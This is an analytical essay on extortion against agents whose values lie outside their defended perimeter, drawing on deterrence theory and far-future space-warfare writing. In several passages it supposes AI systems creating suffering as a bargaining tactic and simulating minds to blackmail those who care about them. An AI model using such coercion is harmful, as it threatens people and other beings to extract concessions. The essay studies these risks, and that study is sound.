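# Threats against values held outside an agent's defended perimeter

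## Extortion, strong defenses and the values they leave exposed

An agent that nobody can successfully attack may still care about things it cannot protect. Other agents can then extort it by threatening those things. Recent writing about the far future and advanced AI discusses how serious this problem is and whether anything can be done about it, which are questions from game theory and the study of deterrence.

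Suppose that one power holds a territory no rival can invade. Its people do not want animals to suffer anywhere, at home or abroad, and they want the same for digital minds, meaning computer programs that can feel, if such programs are possible. A neighboring power that is indifferent to suffering announces that it will build an enormous complex of factory farms on its own land unless it receives a tenth of the first power's resources. The first power can hand over the resources, or it can refuse and the farms will be built. Its border defenses make no difference to either outcome.

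*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the research group Forethought, gives a similar example. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he does not value at all. Whether Bob lets the animals suffer or gives up the resources, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

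Would such a threat work against a power that is otherwise secure? If so, what could the power do about it, given that it already has the best defenses available?

### Extortion and trade

*Extortion* here means committing to make another agent worse off than it would otherwise have been unless that agent makes a *concession*, such as giving up resources or territory or promising to stay out of some region. The agent making the threat is the *threatener* and the other is the *target*. An agent can be a person, a state or an AI system.

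The hard part of the definition is "than it would otherwise have been". The comparison is with a *baseline*, which is what the threatener would have done if it had no hope of extracting a concession. Suppose the neighbor had always meant to build the farms because its people like meat. Then its offer to stop is a trade, because it gives up something it wanted in return for a concession from the first power, and both benefit. If the neighbor has no use for the farms and planned them only after learning that somebody would make concessions to prevent them, the same offer is extortion. A case can also be mixed. A neighbor that wanted ten farms and announces a thousand is offering a trade on ten of them and practicing extortion with the rest.

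The line between trade and extortion can also be crossed gradually. One of Forethought's examples of an honest moral trade is buying a caged bird to set it free. A seller who notices the demand and starts catching extra birds for customers to release has moved closer to extortion, perhaps without realizing it. It is also hard for outsiders to tell what a threatener would have done otherwise, and the threatener has every reason to insist that it wanted the farms all along.

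Forethought distinguishes threats from ordinary trades by what each party thinks of the arrangement as a whole. Both parties to an ordinary trade can agree that the commitments and enforcement behind it have made the world no worse. When someone makes a threat, at least one party may wish that nobody had made it, even if that party gave in and the threatened harm never happened.

A threat also has to be believable. Once the first power has refused, building the farms costs the neighbor money and gains it nothing. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that carrying out a threat generally involves the direct costs of causing the harm and sometimes the risk of retaliation or legal action. A target that expects the neighbor to weigh these costs after a refusal will ignore the threat. So the neighbor needs a *commitment*, a way of binding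 its future actions that others can verify. Some commitments are hard to make in human societies. For example, Clifton observes that the law does not usually let a threatener publicly ask to be locked up if it fails to carry out its threat. If the target refuses and the threatener goes ahead anyway, the harm occurs, and this is called an *executed threat*.

A target's *defended perimeter* is the region and assets it can protect from outside interference using an acceptable amount of resources. An *outside value* is something the target cares about for its own sake that lies beyond that perimeter, like the animals on the neighbor's land. *Defense dominance* is a state of technology in which protecting something takes far fewer resources than attacking it. Under strong defense dominance, agents can hold their perimeters against much richer rivals, but some of what they care about may still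 lie outside them.

### Where the question comes from

People began to ask this in research on *s-risks*, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* takes its definition from a 2016 text by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor and cites little earlier work. The guide sorts s-risks by cause into those that would be side effects of another project, those that would come about without any agent's involvement, and those that would be deliberate.

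Extortion is deliberate, although the agent responsible need not be cruel. DiGiovanni describes AI systems with different goals that fail to reach a compromise and create something terrible as a tactic, even though none of them wants it for its own sake. They would all have reason to avoid this, since it leaves everyone worse off, but states have the same reason to avoid war. The known explanations for why rational states fight anyway would also apply to AI systems, at least insofar as they behave like the rational players of game theory.

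Clifton's 2020 paper turned this worry into a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on s-risks. Clifton lists extortion alongside destructive conflict as a failure of cooperation, and expects advanced AI to change how well agents can make commitments and read one another's intentions. Clifton includes the balance between offensive and defensive capabilities among the things researchers would need to understand, along with a proposal, which Clifton calls little discussed, for deflecting threats onto a substitute goal.

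Five years later there was still little public writing on threats. Forethought calls it "very limited" and explains that just learning about the topic can sometimes make threats more likely, so people who work on it are reluctant to circulate what they find. The writers add that they had not looked into the issue much themselves, despite thinking it important. The state of the field is hard to judge because unpublished work may exist, and it may contain good objections to the published arguments. The lack of a published refutation is therefore weaker evidence for a claim here than it would be in most subjects.

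### The power to hurt

The underlying idea is much older, and its best-known statement concerns armies. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966), an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, distinguished two things that military force can do. The first, which he called brute force, is to take what a country wants and keep what it has by repelling, occupying, seizing and disarming. He pointed out that this doesn't depend on the enemy's wishes, since forcible action works on weeds and floods as well as on armies.

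Force can also hurt people. Hurting someone gains nothing directly, so unless it is done for sport or revenge, it must be meant to influence what somebody does. Schelling therefore treated the power to hurt as a kind of bargaining power.

The power to hurt differs from strength in several ways. Opposing strengths can cancel each other out, as when two armies hold each other at a border, but two sides that can hurt each other remain just as vulnerable, though each may become more reluctant to start. Brute force succeeds when a country uses it, whereas a threat succeeds when the threatener never has to carry it out. The power to hurt also depends on information. The threatener has to know what the victim treasures. The victim has to understand what will bring the harm on and what will prevent it, and has to believe that giving in will prevent it, because someone who expects to die whatever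 he does has no reason to cooperate.

Schelling also said that for this sort of bargain to be possible, the victim's pain must be worth little to the threatener compared with what the victim can do for it, and giving in must be less bad for the victim than the harm would be. The neighbor in the invented case meets the first condition, since it does not care about suffering and does want resources. The case meets the second only if the first power minds the farms more than it minds losing a tenth of what it has. A neighbor that liked suffering more than resources would be more frightening, but it would not accept resources in exchange for holding back.

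The neighbor has leverage because the target cares about the animals. In one of Schelling's examples, drivers contest the right of way by threatening a collision, and the threat fails against an unmanned vehicle because there is nobody inside to fear being hit. Fortress owners who cared only about the fortress would be in much the same position and could ignore the neighbor's threat.

Schelling treats hostages as the purest form of the power to hurt. Caesar kept several hundred from the Gallic tribes he distrusted, so he could threaten those tribes without sending an expedition into their country. But he had to get the hostages first, and for most of history this kind of access was difficult because armies stood between the enemy and the people it might want to hurt. Schelling called military victory "the price of admission". He argued that nuclear weapons mattered so much because they let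 a country do monstrous damage to another without first defeating its army.

There have always been cases where an attacker could hurt people without first defeating their defenders. In the Algerian war, French troops tried to keep the nationalists away from their victims but could not, because the two groups lived side by side. A value held outside the defended perimeter is a more extreme exception. If an agent cares about the welfare of animals, a neighbor can threaten animals already on the neighbor's own land, or breed them there, without winning a war, firing a missile over the wall or getting close to anyone.

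### Denial and punishment

Deterrence theory makes a closely related distinction from the defender's side. *Deterrence by denial* means convincing an attacker that the attack will fail, while *deterrence by punishment* means convincing it that it will lose more by attacking than it could win. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on denial strategies, traces the distinction to Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), though Snyder had already written a Princeton monograph on it in 1959. He also distinguished deterrence, which works on the enemy's intentions, from defense, which reduces the enemy's capability to do damage.

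A wall is close to pure denial. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND Corporation report, says that pure denial may be impossible to distinguish from simple defense. A state that deters by punishment, by contrast, can threaten harm unrelated to the aggression itself. For example, it can respond to an invasion in one place by damaging something the invader values in another.

A rough formula helps to show what the wall does and does not do. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, gives it as the work of the political scientist Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the aggressor believes that

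$$p(C + R) > (1 - p)B$$

where $p$ is the probability that the defender responds, $C$ is the cost to the aggressor, $R$ is the damage it expects to suffer, and $B$ is what it would gain from the attack. Against an invader, a well-manned wall puts $p$ close to 1. The right-hand side then nearly vanishes, and modest values of $C$ and $R$ are enough to keep the invader at home.

We can apply the same formula to the neighbor's farms. The neighbor never comes near the wall, so the wall's defenders never respond and $p$ is zero. That makes the left-hand side zero and the right-hand side the whole of $B$. If the wall is the only deterrent, any gain makes the threat worthwhile. This stretches the formula somewhat, since George meant it for attacks and it leaves out what the farms would cost the neighbor to build and run, but doubling the wall's height would still change none of the terms.

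To deter the neighbor, the first power could instead try to extend denial to the neighbor's land, which amounts to conquering or policing it, or it could threaten punishment. Deterrence theorists have tended to consider punishment less reliable. *What Deters and Why* reports the classic argument that anyone can see a capability to deny, while the prospect of punishment depends on guesses about the other side's intentions. Yamashita likewise considers a response generally less likely under punishment, because a defender who fears retaliation will hesitate. The neighbor's own threat has the same weakness, because it is also a threat of punishment and the first power has to guess whether the neighbor would really build the farms.

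Strong defenses do matter somewhat, then. Snyder himself warned that nobody can draw an absolutely sharp line between denial and punishment, and a power with nothing to fear at home might punish others more readily than one that expects retaliation. But if defense dominance holds for everyone, the neighbor also has a wall around its farms, so the first power can neither shut them down nor easily punish the people who run them.

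## What strong defenses block, and for whom

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) considers a war between two civilizations that have nothing left to invent and each control the energy of a whole galaxy. He concludes that a well-prepared defender would almost certainly survive. Millidge is an AI researcher and warns that he isn't a physicist, but very few people have written about such wars, and his essay is the best available case that a power could keep itself safe through defense alone.

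He puts the defender in the Milky Way and the attacker in Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away. The two have roughly equal resources, and neither can travel faster than light or break any other known law of physics. This is close to the best case for an attacker in a war between galaxies, because greater distances make attacking harder.

### Lasers, projectiles and fleets

The attacker's fastest weapon would be a laser. Millidge assumes that the attacker has surrounded its stars with Dyson spheres, vast swarms of solar collectors, which could also power beams aimed at another galaxy. The beams would take few extra resources, because a civilization would want similar equipment for sending power around in peacetime. Almost nothing between the galaxies would absorb the light. In his example the attacker concentrates about $10^{35}$ watts on an area a few hundred kilometers in radius.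 Blowing Earth apart takes about $10^{32}$ joules, so the beam could do it in a thousandth of a second. (Millidge gives ten microseconds, and Wiblin repeats a similar figure in a 2026 video about the essay for 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. The error doesn't affect the argument.) The defender gets no warning, because no sign of the attack can arrive before the beam does.

The beam is hard to aim. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably over that time, but a habitat with engines does not. If a habitat changed its speed by one meter per second, slower than walking pace, five million years of drifting would put it about a thousand times as far from its expected position as Earth is from the Sun. To be sure of hitting it, the attacker would have to cover more than $10^{17}$ patches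 the size of Millidge's beam. A beam wide enough to cover that whole area would spread its power so thinly that it would only warm what it hit.

Millidge's defender extracts hydrogen from stars instead of living around them. It distributes the hydrogen as fuel to billions of habitats on randomly shifting orbits, and it treats anything that must stay in a fixed place as expendable.

An unsigned online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that the laser arrays "thousands of kilometers across" that Millidge mentions are too small to keep a beam narrow over such a distance. Millidge's own numbers support this. He says that a telescope array about 100 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun could pick out a one-kilometer feature in Andromeda. By the same optics, hitting a spot 300 kilometers wide would take an array about 50 million kilometers across, which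 is still small enough to fit around a star. The weapon therefore looks possible but much harder to build than he suggests, which helps the defender. The critic also rejects his idea of sheltering behind black holes, because their gravity would focus some of the light onto whatever was hiding there.

A relativistic kill vehicle is a piece of matter thrown at a large fraction of the speed of light. It needs no explosives, because at 90 percent of light speed each kilogram carries about as much energy as 28 million tons of TNT. The attacker has to supply all of that energy and never gets the mass back, but Millidge thinks a galaxy has enough of both to launch trillions of these vehicles. In the last ten to a hundred thousand years of flight, a vehicle could use onboard sensors to choose a particular habitat and steer toward it.

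Because projectiles are slower than light, the defender gets some warning. A defender that sees the launch of a projectile traveling at 90 percent of light speed has roughly 280,000 years before impact (Millidge rounds this to 250,000). At 99 percent, it has about 25,000. A defender that notices the projectile only at the edge of its galaxy might have decades or centuries, and one that notices it inside the target's solar system has minutes or hours. Attackers can keep their projectiles cold and dark, while defenders can place sensors far outside the galaxy and scatter dust that lights up on impact. Millidge expects detection to favor the defender but doesn't consider this guaranteed.

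A defender that has found a projectile only has to push it off course. Lasers can blind its sensors and burn material off one side, and after that it will probably fly through empty space forever. The critic thinks this is harder than Millidge implies and puts the energy needed to deflect a billion-kilogram projectile at about $10^{20}$ joules. But accelerating the same projectile to 90 percent of light speed takes more than $10^{26}$ joules, about a million times as much. The defender would also need energy for its sensors and for shots wasted on decoys, but a millionfold difference leaves a lot of room for that.

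Invasion fleets are the worst option for an attacker. Ships must carry fuel to slow down on arrival, and that fuel also has to be accelerated at the start. While they brake, their exhaust points at the defender for thousands of years and reveals them. Magnetic sails could replace the fuel by dragging against the thin gas between the stars, but the drag would also produce a visible glow. The survivors would face a civilization with all its industry nearby, while their own supplies were millions of light years away. Millidge expects an attacker to try this only after a very long bombardment, and the attacker would have to wait millions of years to see whether even the first strike had worked.

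The defender has to keep spare factories and sensors in hidden orbits, and it can't build the very dense computers that would allow the fastest thinking. It will also lose some habitats, possibly many over time. But Millidge thinks a civilization defended this way would be very hard to destroy.

### Conquest and threats of conquest

If Millidge is right, an attacker would usually use up more resources in a war than it could gain by taking over what was left. His example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips, which would end up with fewer of them if it invaded its neighbors than if it used only its own galaxy. Wiblin expects the universe to settle into a patchwork, with most galaxies belonging to whoever reached them first.

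Threats of conquest would then fail as well. If a power demanded a tenth of its neighbor's resources and threatened to invade otherwise, the neighbor could refuse and expect to survive. Invading would hurt the threatener more than it helped.

A power that nobody can conquer may still be open to harm. Van Evera, a political scientist who studies the causes of war, uses "defense dominant" to mean that conquest is very difficult. This definition doesn't cover how much damage an attacker can do without conquering anything. Millidge himself says that an attacker could besiege another galaxy indefinitely if it didn't care how many resources it used. Dispersal makes this less frightening because it limits the damage, and the defender can maintain that limit with relatively few resources.

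The larger gap in the argument is that Millidge assumes the defender has nothing to lose outside its own borders. He measures a war by the energy, matter and infrastructure each side loses, and his defender succeeds by surviving while the aggressor wastes its resources. He leaves out diplomacy, as he says in a footnote. Those are reasonable choices in an essay about the physics of war. But the power that cares about animals on its neighbor's land could survive a billion years of bombardment without losing a single habitat while factory farming continued on that land.

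Wiblin suggests that a civilization that wants to stop another from doing something it dislikes could probably do so with far fewer resources through negotiation or trade than through war. This is good advice for the power that hates the farms, but a neighbor that expects such an offer has a reason to start building them.

### The threatener's own defenses

Millidge points out that if the attacker also dispersed, the defender would find it similarly hard to do much damage, so a siege could go on forever. This also matters for extortion, because a target with values outside its perimeter may want to attack the threatener, which would be hard if the threatener had dispersed.

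Rescuing the animals would require an invasion, so rescuers would face every problem that makes invasion fleets a bad idea. Their task may even be harder than a conqueror's, because if they bombard the defenses for a million years before landing, as a conqueror can, they risk killing the animals they came to save.

The target could instead try to destroy the farms from home. If the neighbor had built them around a star, a laser might work very well, because anything on a predictable orbit is easy to hit and the neighbor would get no warning. The animals would die too, but the target might accept that if it thought life on the farms was worse than death. The neighbor can prevent such an attack by putting the farms in moving habitats, as the target does with its own people. Millidge also expects a dispersed galaxy to look from outside like an even spread of waste heat, so the target might not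 know which habitats to aim at.

Retaliation has similar limits. Millidge advises defenders to keep enough weapons to strike back, but expects the second strike to be weaker than the first because the aggressor has had millions of years to prepare for it. A neighbor planning extortion could also disperse before announcing its threat. Retaliation might still hurt the neighbor, if only by forcing it to stay dispersed. Other powers might join in, and Millidge thinks wars between galaxies would be visible enough to attract them. But a neighbor that mistreats animals at home isn't firing weapons at other powers, so outsiders have less to see, and if they intervened they would face the same defenses.

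A very rich target might hope to win by outspending the neighbor. Suppose that an attacker has to spend $k$ times as much as a defender to overcome it, and that the target has $W$ times the neighbor's resources. With both sides spending everything they have, the target can break in only if

$$W > k$$

If $k$ is 2, large powers can police much smaller ones, but if $k$ is 1,000, even a neighbor with a five-hundredth of the target's resources is safe from invasion by the target. Stronger defenses therefore allow smaller powers to make threats against much larger ones that fear of invasion would otherwise have deterred.

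We don't know what $k$ would be. The deflection figures suggest it is huge, but they describe one projectile meeting one laser, and a war would involve much more. The critic says Millidge's result is almost circular because he assumes equal opponents, though opponents are usually unequal. This seems somewhat overstated, since Millidge gives physical reasons why attacking takes more resources than defending. But he has shown at most that equals can't conquer each other, not that a small extortionist would be safe from a much larger target.

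### Moving the border outward

Since the target can't easily cross its neighbor's border, it might try to extend its own, so that less of what it cares about lies outside. This is easiest in unclaimed space. According to Wiblin, a settlement phase of a few million years largely determines who will own what in the long run. A civilization that arrives early can decide how animals and digital minds live in each galaxy it settles, and nobody else can build farms there. But its rivals can settle galaxies too, and they will be just as hard to remove.

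Watching a region is easier than governing it. Millidge imagines rings of sensor stations reaching hundreds of thousands or even millions of light years beyond the defender's galaxy. If two neighbors both built such rings, their stations would meet in the space between them. Each could then see much of what the other launched, but neither would control what happens in the other's habitats.

The target could also defend third parties. But defenders have the advantage because their sensors, lasers and factories are nearby, so a promise to protect people in another galaxy is worth little unless the target has already built all of this around them. Those people would have to agree to host a foreign power's weapons. If they do, the arrangement could work well against outside attackers, but it does nothing for third parties who already live under the threatener's rule.

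None of these measures work inside the threatener's own territory, because protecting the animals there would still require conquering it. The more third parties and empty space the target protects, the more reason a threatener has to do its harm at home.

A target could get around this only by acting before the neighbor has any defenses. Jordan Stone's essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) describes what that might involve. Stone worries that some star system will eventually do something catastrophic. If each of $n$ independent systems has a small chance $p$ of doing so per century, the chance that at least one has done it after $t$ centuries is

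$$1 - (1-p)^{nt}$$

With 100 million systems and a one-in-a-billion chance for each per century, the total risk is about 10 percent in the first century and over 99 percent after fifty centuries. The same arithmetic would apply to extortion. A power with values outside its defenses would depend on none of its many secure neighbors ever deciding to threaten those values. The formula assumes that the systems act independently and that $p$ never falls. If most civilizations settle into stable values that rule out such acts, the total risk could stay low.

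Stone's remedy is a government that spreads at least as fast as the settlers. It would have to be impossible to overthrow or evade, know every route to astronomical suffering, watch for anyone taking one, and have the power to stop them. It would also need to bring any alien civilizations into the system or cooperate with them. Stone admits that several of these requirements "basically describe God" and that the plan sounds authoritarian. It might deprive extortionists of a safe place to operate, but it would also leave nobody outside to resist if the government had bad values. The government would have to be in place before the settlers leave, or at least before they become independent. If aliens already hold other galaxies behind strong defenses, the government could only ask for their cooperation.

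### Could attackers have the advantage after all?

People were studying these questions well before Millidge. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe wrote in 2019 about how the balance between offense and defense changes as both sides invest more, and Clifton cites them in the 2020 research agenda. Van Evera says that conquering has almost never been easier than defending on Earth. When he calls a period "offense dominant", he means only that attacking was easier than usual.

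Millidge's case for defense is weakest for young civilizations. The defender he considers safe is mature, widely dispersed, and expects trouble. Humanity lives on one planet with a predictable orbit, and any galaxy-wide civilization nearby could destroy it with a laser. Spreading to a few other planets or building a Dyson sphere wouldn't help much, because their locations would be predictable too. Wiblin thinks humans could put backups of their civilization on random orbits around the Sun within a thousand years, and that an attack before then is very unlikely.

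In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2023) argues that any advanced alien civilization we met would probably be an artificial general intelligence and a threat to our existence. One of Naudé's two arguments relies on the Dark Forest hypothesis, which holds that civilizations hide because revealing themselves invites a first strike. That fear is plausible for a civilization on a single planet, but less so for Millidge's dispersed defenders, who would survive the strike and could retaliate.

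The defender's advantage also depends on distance. Between neighboring solar systems, or rival factions in one galaxy, the delay in aiming a laser shrinks from millions of years to years or centuries, and Millidge gives the defender only a small advantage. The philosopher Phil Torres has argued that colonizing space would lead to the dangerous situation Thomas Hobbes described, in which powers without a common government fear one another. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a published reply, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive", but also calls for any plan for space to take s-risks seriously. Weaker defenses have mixed effects on extortion. If the neighbor with the farms lives one star away, $k$ may be close to 1, and a richer power might be able to shut the farms down, but the richer power's own habitats would also be easier to attack.

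Self-replicating probes are another worry. A single small machine that slipped through could use local material to copy itself and build weapons, then fire from inside the defender's galaxy with a delay of hundreds or thousands of years. Millidge thinks a defender could find and destroy such machines if it tracked nearly everything that moved or used energy. Wiblin adds that the tracking would have to work almost perfectly, even under heavy bombardment. Stone can't think of any defense against a probe that studies the defender's weapons and redesigns itself to beat them, and guesses that self-replicating machines would have a 75 percent chance of ending a galactic civilization. However, the scenario Stone quotes at length involves probes killing young civilizations as they appear, which is much easier than defeating an established one. If the probes did work, a target could send its own probes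 to the neighbor's farms.

Millidge makes an exception for attackers with ideological motives, since they may keep fighting long after it stops making economic sense. Attackers that want destruction more than any payment are dangerous, but they have no use for extortion. The exception also covers the target, because a power that abhors the farms might accept enormous losses as an attacker for its cause. It could besiege its neighbor for millions of years, and the neighbor would know this, but the siege would not free any animals unless the neighbor gave in.

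Stone also argues more generally that attackers will win in the end. Countries take centuries to build, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour, so at the limits of technology we should expect destructive power to exceed any defense. Stone calls this a minority view among the people they have discussed it with. The example applies better to fixed targets, like cities, than to Millidge's habitats, and Stone also gives dispersal as the answer to interstellar lasers.

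Stone's best case is vacuum decay. Empty space may be only temporarily stable, and if a small region dropped to a lower-energy state, the change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Dispersal wouldn't help anyone it reached. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) contacted 105 physicists and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6 percent chance that such a change is physically possible. When asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could then trigger it, 11 gave a probability of zero and five gave 90 percent or more. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 percent on this question, but the five high answers alone would bring it to at least 22.5 percent, so either the average or the breakdown must be wrong. The answers are also too far apart for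 an average to mean much. *Destroying the universe*, an online essay, puts the chance that empty space is unstable in this way at about 90 percent but expresses doubt that even a galactic civilization could set off the decay.

Vacuum decay would be useless for conquest, since it would leave nothing to take, but it might let a single power destroy everyone within reach, however well defended. The target of a threat might have this option even if it could neither rescue the animals nor punish the people who mistreated them. Stone thinks anyone who destroyed a galaxy would most likely do it to end astronomical suffering there, and considers deliberately leaving a way to destroy the galaxy in case its government fails to prevent such suffering.

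## Which values lie outside the perimeter and how they can be harmed

We can write how good the target thinks the world is as the sum of two terms:

$$U = u(\text{inside}) + v(\text{outside})$$

Here $u$ measures how well things are going within the defended perimeter, and $v$ measures how well they are going everywhere else, both by the target's own standards. A perfect defense stops other agents from changing anything inside without permission, so nobody else can lower $u$. It does nothing for $v$. The target's exposure to a particular threatener is the amount by which that threatener could lower $v$:

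$$E = v(\text{baseline}) - v(\text{worst outcome the threatener can cause})$$

For the power that hates its neighbor's farms, $E$ is how much worse it considers a world with the farms than one without them. If $E$ is smaller than what the target would lose by conceding, the target has no reason to concede.

The model assumes the two terms are separable. Some people object to factory farms only because reading about them is upsetting. Their loss occurs at home, and they can prevent it by not reading. Someone who cares about the animals for their own sake gains nothing by not reading, and would refuse a drug that made her believe the farms had closed.

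Suppose there are three powers that nobody can invade, and each values its home at 100 units. The first cares about nothing beyond its border. The second also cares about an ally and counts the ally's losses at half weight. The third counts everyone's losses in full, including those of animals. A neighbor demands resources that each power values at 10 units. The neighbor can destroy a colony that the ally values at 30 units, or it can build farms that cause 4 units of suffering for each unit of resources it spends on them.

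| Target | Exposure through the ally's colony | Exposure if the neighbor spends 10 on farms | Exposure if it spends 100 on farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely local | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cares about its ally | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Impartial | 30 | 40 | 400 |

The local power can ignore all of these threats. The second power would rather give up 10 units than see its ally lose the colony, but it won't give up anything to prevent farms. The impartial power, if it takes each threat at face value, would rather give up what is demanded every time, and the richest neighbor can threaten it with losses four times the value of its whole home. A neighbor can keep building farms as long as it has resources, whereas it can destroy the colony only once, however rich it becomes.

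### Harm the threatener makes at home

In Forethought's example, Alice needs only land, feed and a few animals to breed her own hostages, whereas a kidnapper has to catch somebody the victim loves.

DiGiovanni cites figures showing that people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, with the number rising to about 70 billion by 2020. They weren't trying to put pressure on anyone by doing this.

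Digital minds that can suffer, if they are possible, might be even easier to produce in large numbers. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on the ethics of digital minds, points out that anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so their number could grow exponentially until something else limits it. This argument applies to minds whose work pays for more hardware. Minds that exist only to suffer would earn nothing, so a threatener would have to pay for their hardware.

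It might also own suffering minds already. DiGiovanni worries that future civilizations will force digital minds to do the computing they need, and it is unclear how easily anyone could design such workers not to suffer. Suffering that it would have caused anyway is part of the baseline, so it doesn't count toward $E$.

Bob can probably observe what happens on Alice's farms, because she gains nothing from a threat he never notices and so has every reason to show him. But his defenses don't protect the animals there.

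People who care about farmed animals don't seem to face threats like this today, possibly because they are scattered and have no shared funds, so a threatener would have nobody to send its demand to. A state or an AI system that cared about animals and controlled a galaxy would be a much more attractive target.

### Third parties

A threatener can harm somebody else's people only if it can reach them. If strong defenses are available to everyone, most established powers are out of reach, and the people at risk are those who already live under the threatener's rule or who have no defenses. The second group could be large. DiGiovanni mentions an estimate that billions of planets in the Milky Way might be able to sustain life, and any beings on them without advanced technology could do little to resist a visitor from space.

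Third-party victims can often tell the target what is happening to them, at least if they can talk and the threatener lets them. Any defenses the target has already built around them shrink the exposed part of $v$.

A third party such as an ally can also act for itself, unlike animals bred for use in a threat. It might fight, move away or make its own deal with the threatener, and it might not want the target to give in on its behalf.

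If the threatener can only kill third parties, the harm is limited to the value of what it destroys. But if it can capture them, it might keep them alive in misery or force them to have children who will also suffer. It is then producing new harm on its own territory, and it can produce more as it acquires more resources.

### Totals, survival and absence

Some values aren't tied to a place. An agent might care about the total amount of suffering in the universe, which anyone with resources can increase from anywhere. The agent has no single place to guard and can't easily measure the total. A neighbor might close the farms that inspectors visit and open others elsewhere, leaving total suffering unchanged.

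Creating happiness at home to offset the farms doesn't reduce the target's exposure if it was already creating as much as it could, because the farms still leave the world worse than it would otherwise have been.

An agent may instead want something to survive somewhere, such as a species, a language or a work of art. This kind of value is easy to defend, because a threatener would have to control every surviving example, and the agent can prevent that by keeping one inside its defended perimeter. If the agent cares only that at least one example survives, the destruction of all the others does not matter to it.

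The wish that something should exist nowhere is much harder to defend. Suppose a power can't bear the thought of a certain idol existing anywhere in the universe. The power would have to police every workshop there is, because a threatener needs only one to make the idol.

Somebody who wants to protect every example of a thing has a similar problem. To show how trade can satisfy unusual tastes, Forethought describes a multimillionaire who wants to own every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could buy most of them, since other collectors would prefer his money. But any collector who still had one could threaten to melt it, and the coins the multimillionaire already owned wouldn't make up for the loss.

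### Simulations and places nobody can inspect

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of advanced AI, uses the term *mind crime* for an AI's mistreatment of morally significant minds within its own computations. For example, an AI might simulate humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroy them. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of this part of the book for an online reading group, lists blackmail among other reasons an AI might simulate such minds. The AI could threaten to mistreat them unless somebody who cared about them made a concession.

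A reader commenting on the summary objected that mind crime doesn't belong among the catastrophes in that chapter, because it "doesn't stop actual humans from doing their human things". The objection seems fair as a point about classification, and it also describes the kind of threat that a border defense can't block.

Simulated minds can suffer only if simulations can be conscious. *Sims and Vulnerability*, an article on the ethics of creating simulated minds, quotes a standard argument that they might be. Neuroscientists generally accept that consciousness is a property or product of the brain. Brain cells obey the laws of physics, so mathematics can describe what they do, and a computer can carry out that mathematics as precisely as we like. The argument concludes only that a simulated brain might be conscious, and DiGiovanni notes that the idea is philosophically controversial.

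A target that is unsure whether a harm is real can multiply the harm by the chance that it is. If the target gives simulated suffering a 10 percent chance of being real suffering, a threat against simulated minds loses nine-tenths of its force. But if the neighbor can run a thousand simulated minds for the price of keeping one animal, and the target would care as much about a mind that really suffers as about an animal, the threat is still a hundred times as strong as a threat against animals at the same price.

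The threatener has to control a computer and know how to build a mind that suffers. This may be harder than it sounds, because nobody knows which computations would be conscious. Meanwhile, the target may see only a building that uses a lot of electricity. The same machines could be forecasting the weather, and even if inspectors could read the programs, they would need a theory of consciousness to know what they were looking at. The target also can't destroy the simulation without reaching the computer and any backup copies. (Whether it should believe a threat that it can't check is a separate problem.)

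A neighbor could also threaten to send machines somewhere the target can never see and have them build farms or computers there. The neighbor must be in contact with the target when it makes the threat, because it has to deliver its demand. An agent that can never communicate with the target may do terrible things, but it can't extort the target in the ordinary sense.

### What makes a value easy to threaten

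We can describe most of the differences between these cases with one more formula. If a threatener spends $r$ units of resources on harm, the target's exposure is roughly

$$E = \min(B,\; w\,h\,r)$$

where $h$ is the harm that each unit of resources can do, $w$ is the weight that the target gives to events in that place, and $B$ is the greatest loss that its values allow. The farms example used $h = 4$ and no limit $B$, with $w = 1$ for the impartial power and $w = 0$ for the other two.

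The weight $w$ depends on whether a group cares where things happen. Forethought suggests that some groups might value resources in our own solar system more than those in distant galaxies, while others would be indifferent to location. If a group cares about nothing beyond the solar system, nobody can extort it by building farms in Andromeda. A threatener would have to act inside the solar system, where the group can defend itself.

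People might also care less about suffering when they can't do anything about it, which DiGiovanni mentions as a hypothesis about why wild animals get so little attention. This indifference may not protect people from threats about distant places, because an extortionist who offers to prevent the suffering in return for a concession makes it preventable. People who had ignored distant farms might start to care when the demand arrived.

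The limit $B$ depends partly on whether the agent considers anything worse than nothing. Millidge's paperclip-making AI would lose something if a neighbor melted the paperclips it had left outside its perimeter, but the neighbor could then do no further harm there, because the number of paperclips can't fall below zero. An agent that hates suffering doesn't have this protection, because a neighbor can always create more suffering, even on a planet that was empty.

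A limit on how good the world can get may also reduce the harm from threats, depending on how the agent combines good and bad. Suppose that an agent thinks value can't rise above 100, and that the universe contains good things worth 1,000 and bad things worth 50. If the agent subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the limit, it gets 950, which it cuts to 100. A threatener would have to add more than 850 units of bad to lower that total. If the agent instead applies the limit to the good things alone and then subtracts the bad, it gets 50, and anything bad that a threatener adds lowers the total further. Forethought therefore expects executed threats to do much less damage to the value of the future if the limit is applied after subtracting, provided that bad things don't weigh much more heavily than good ones.

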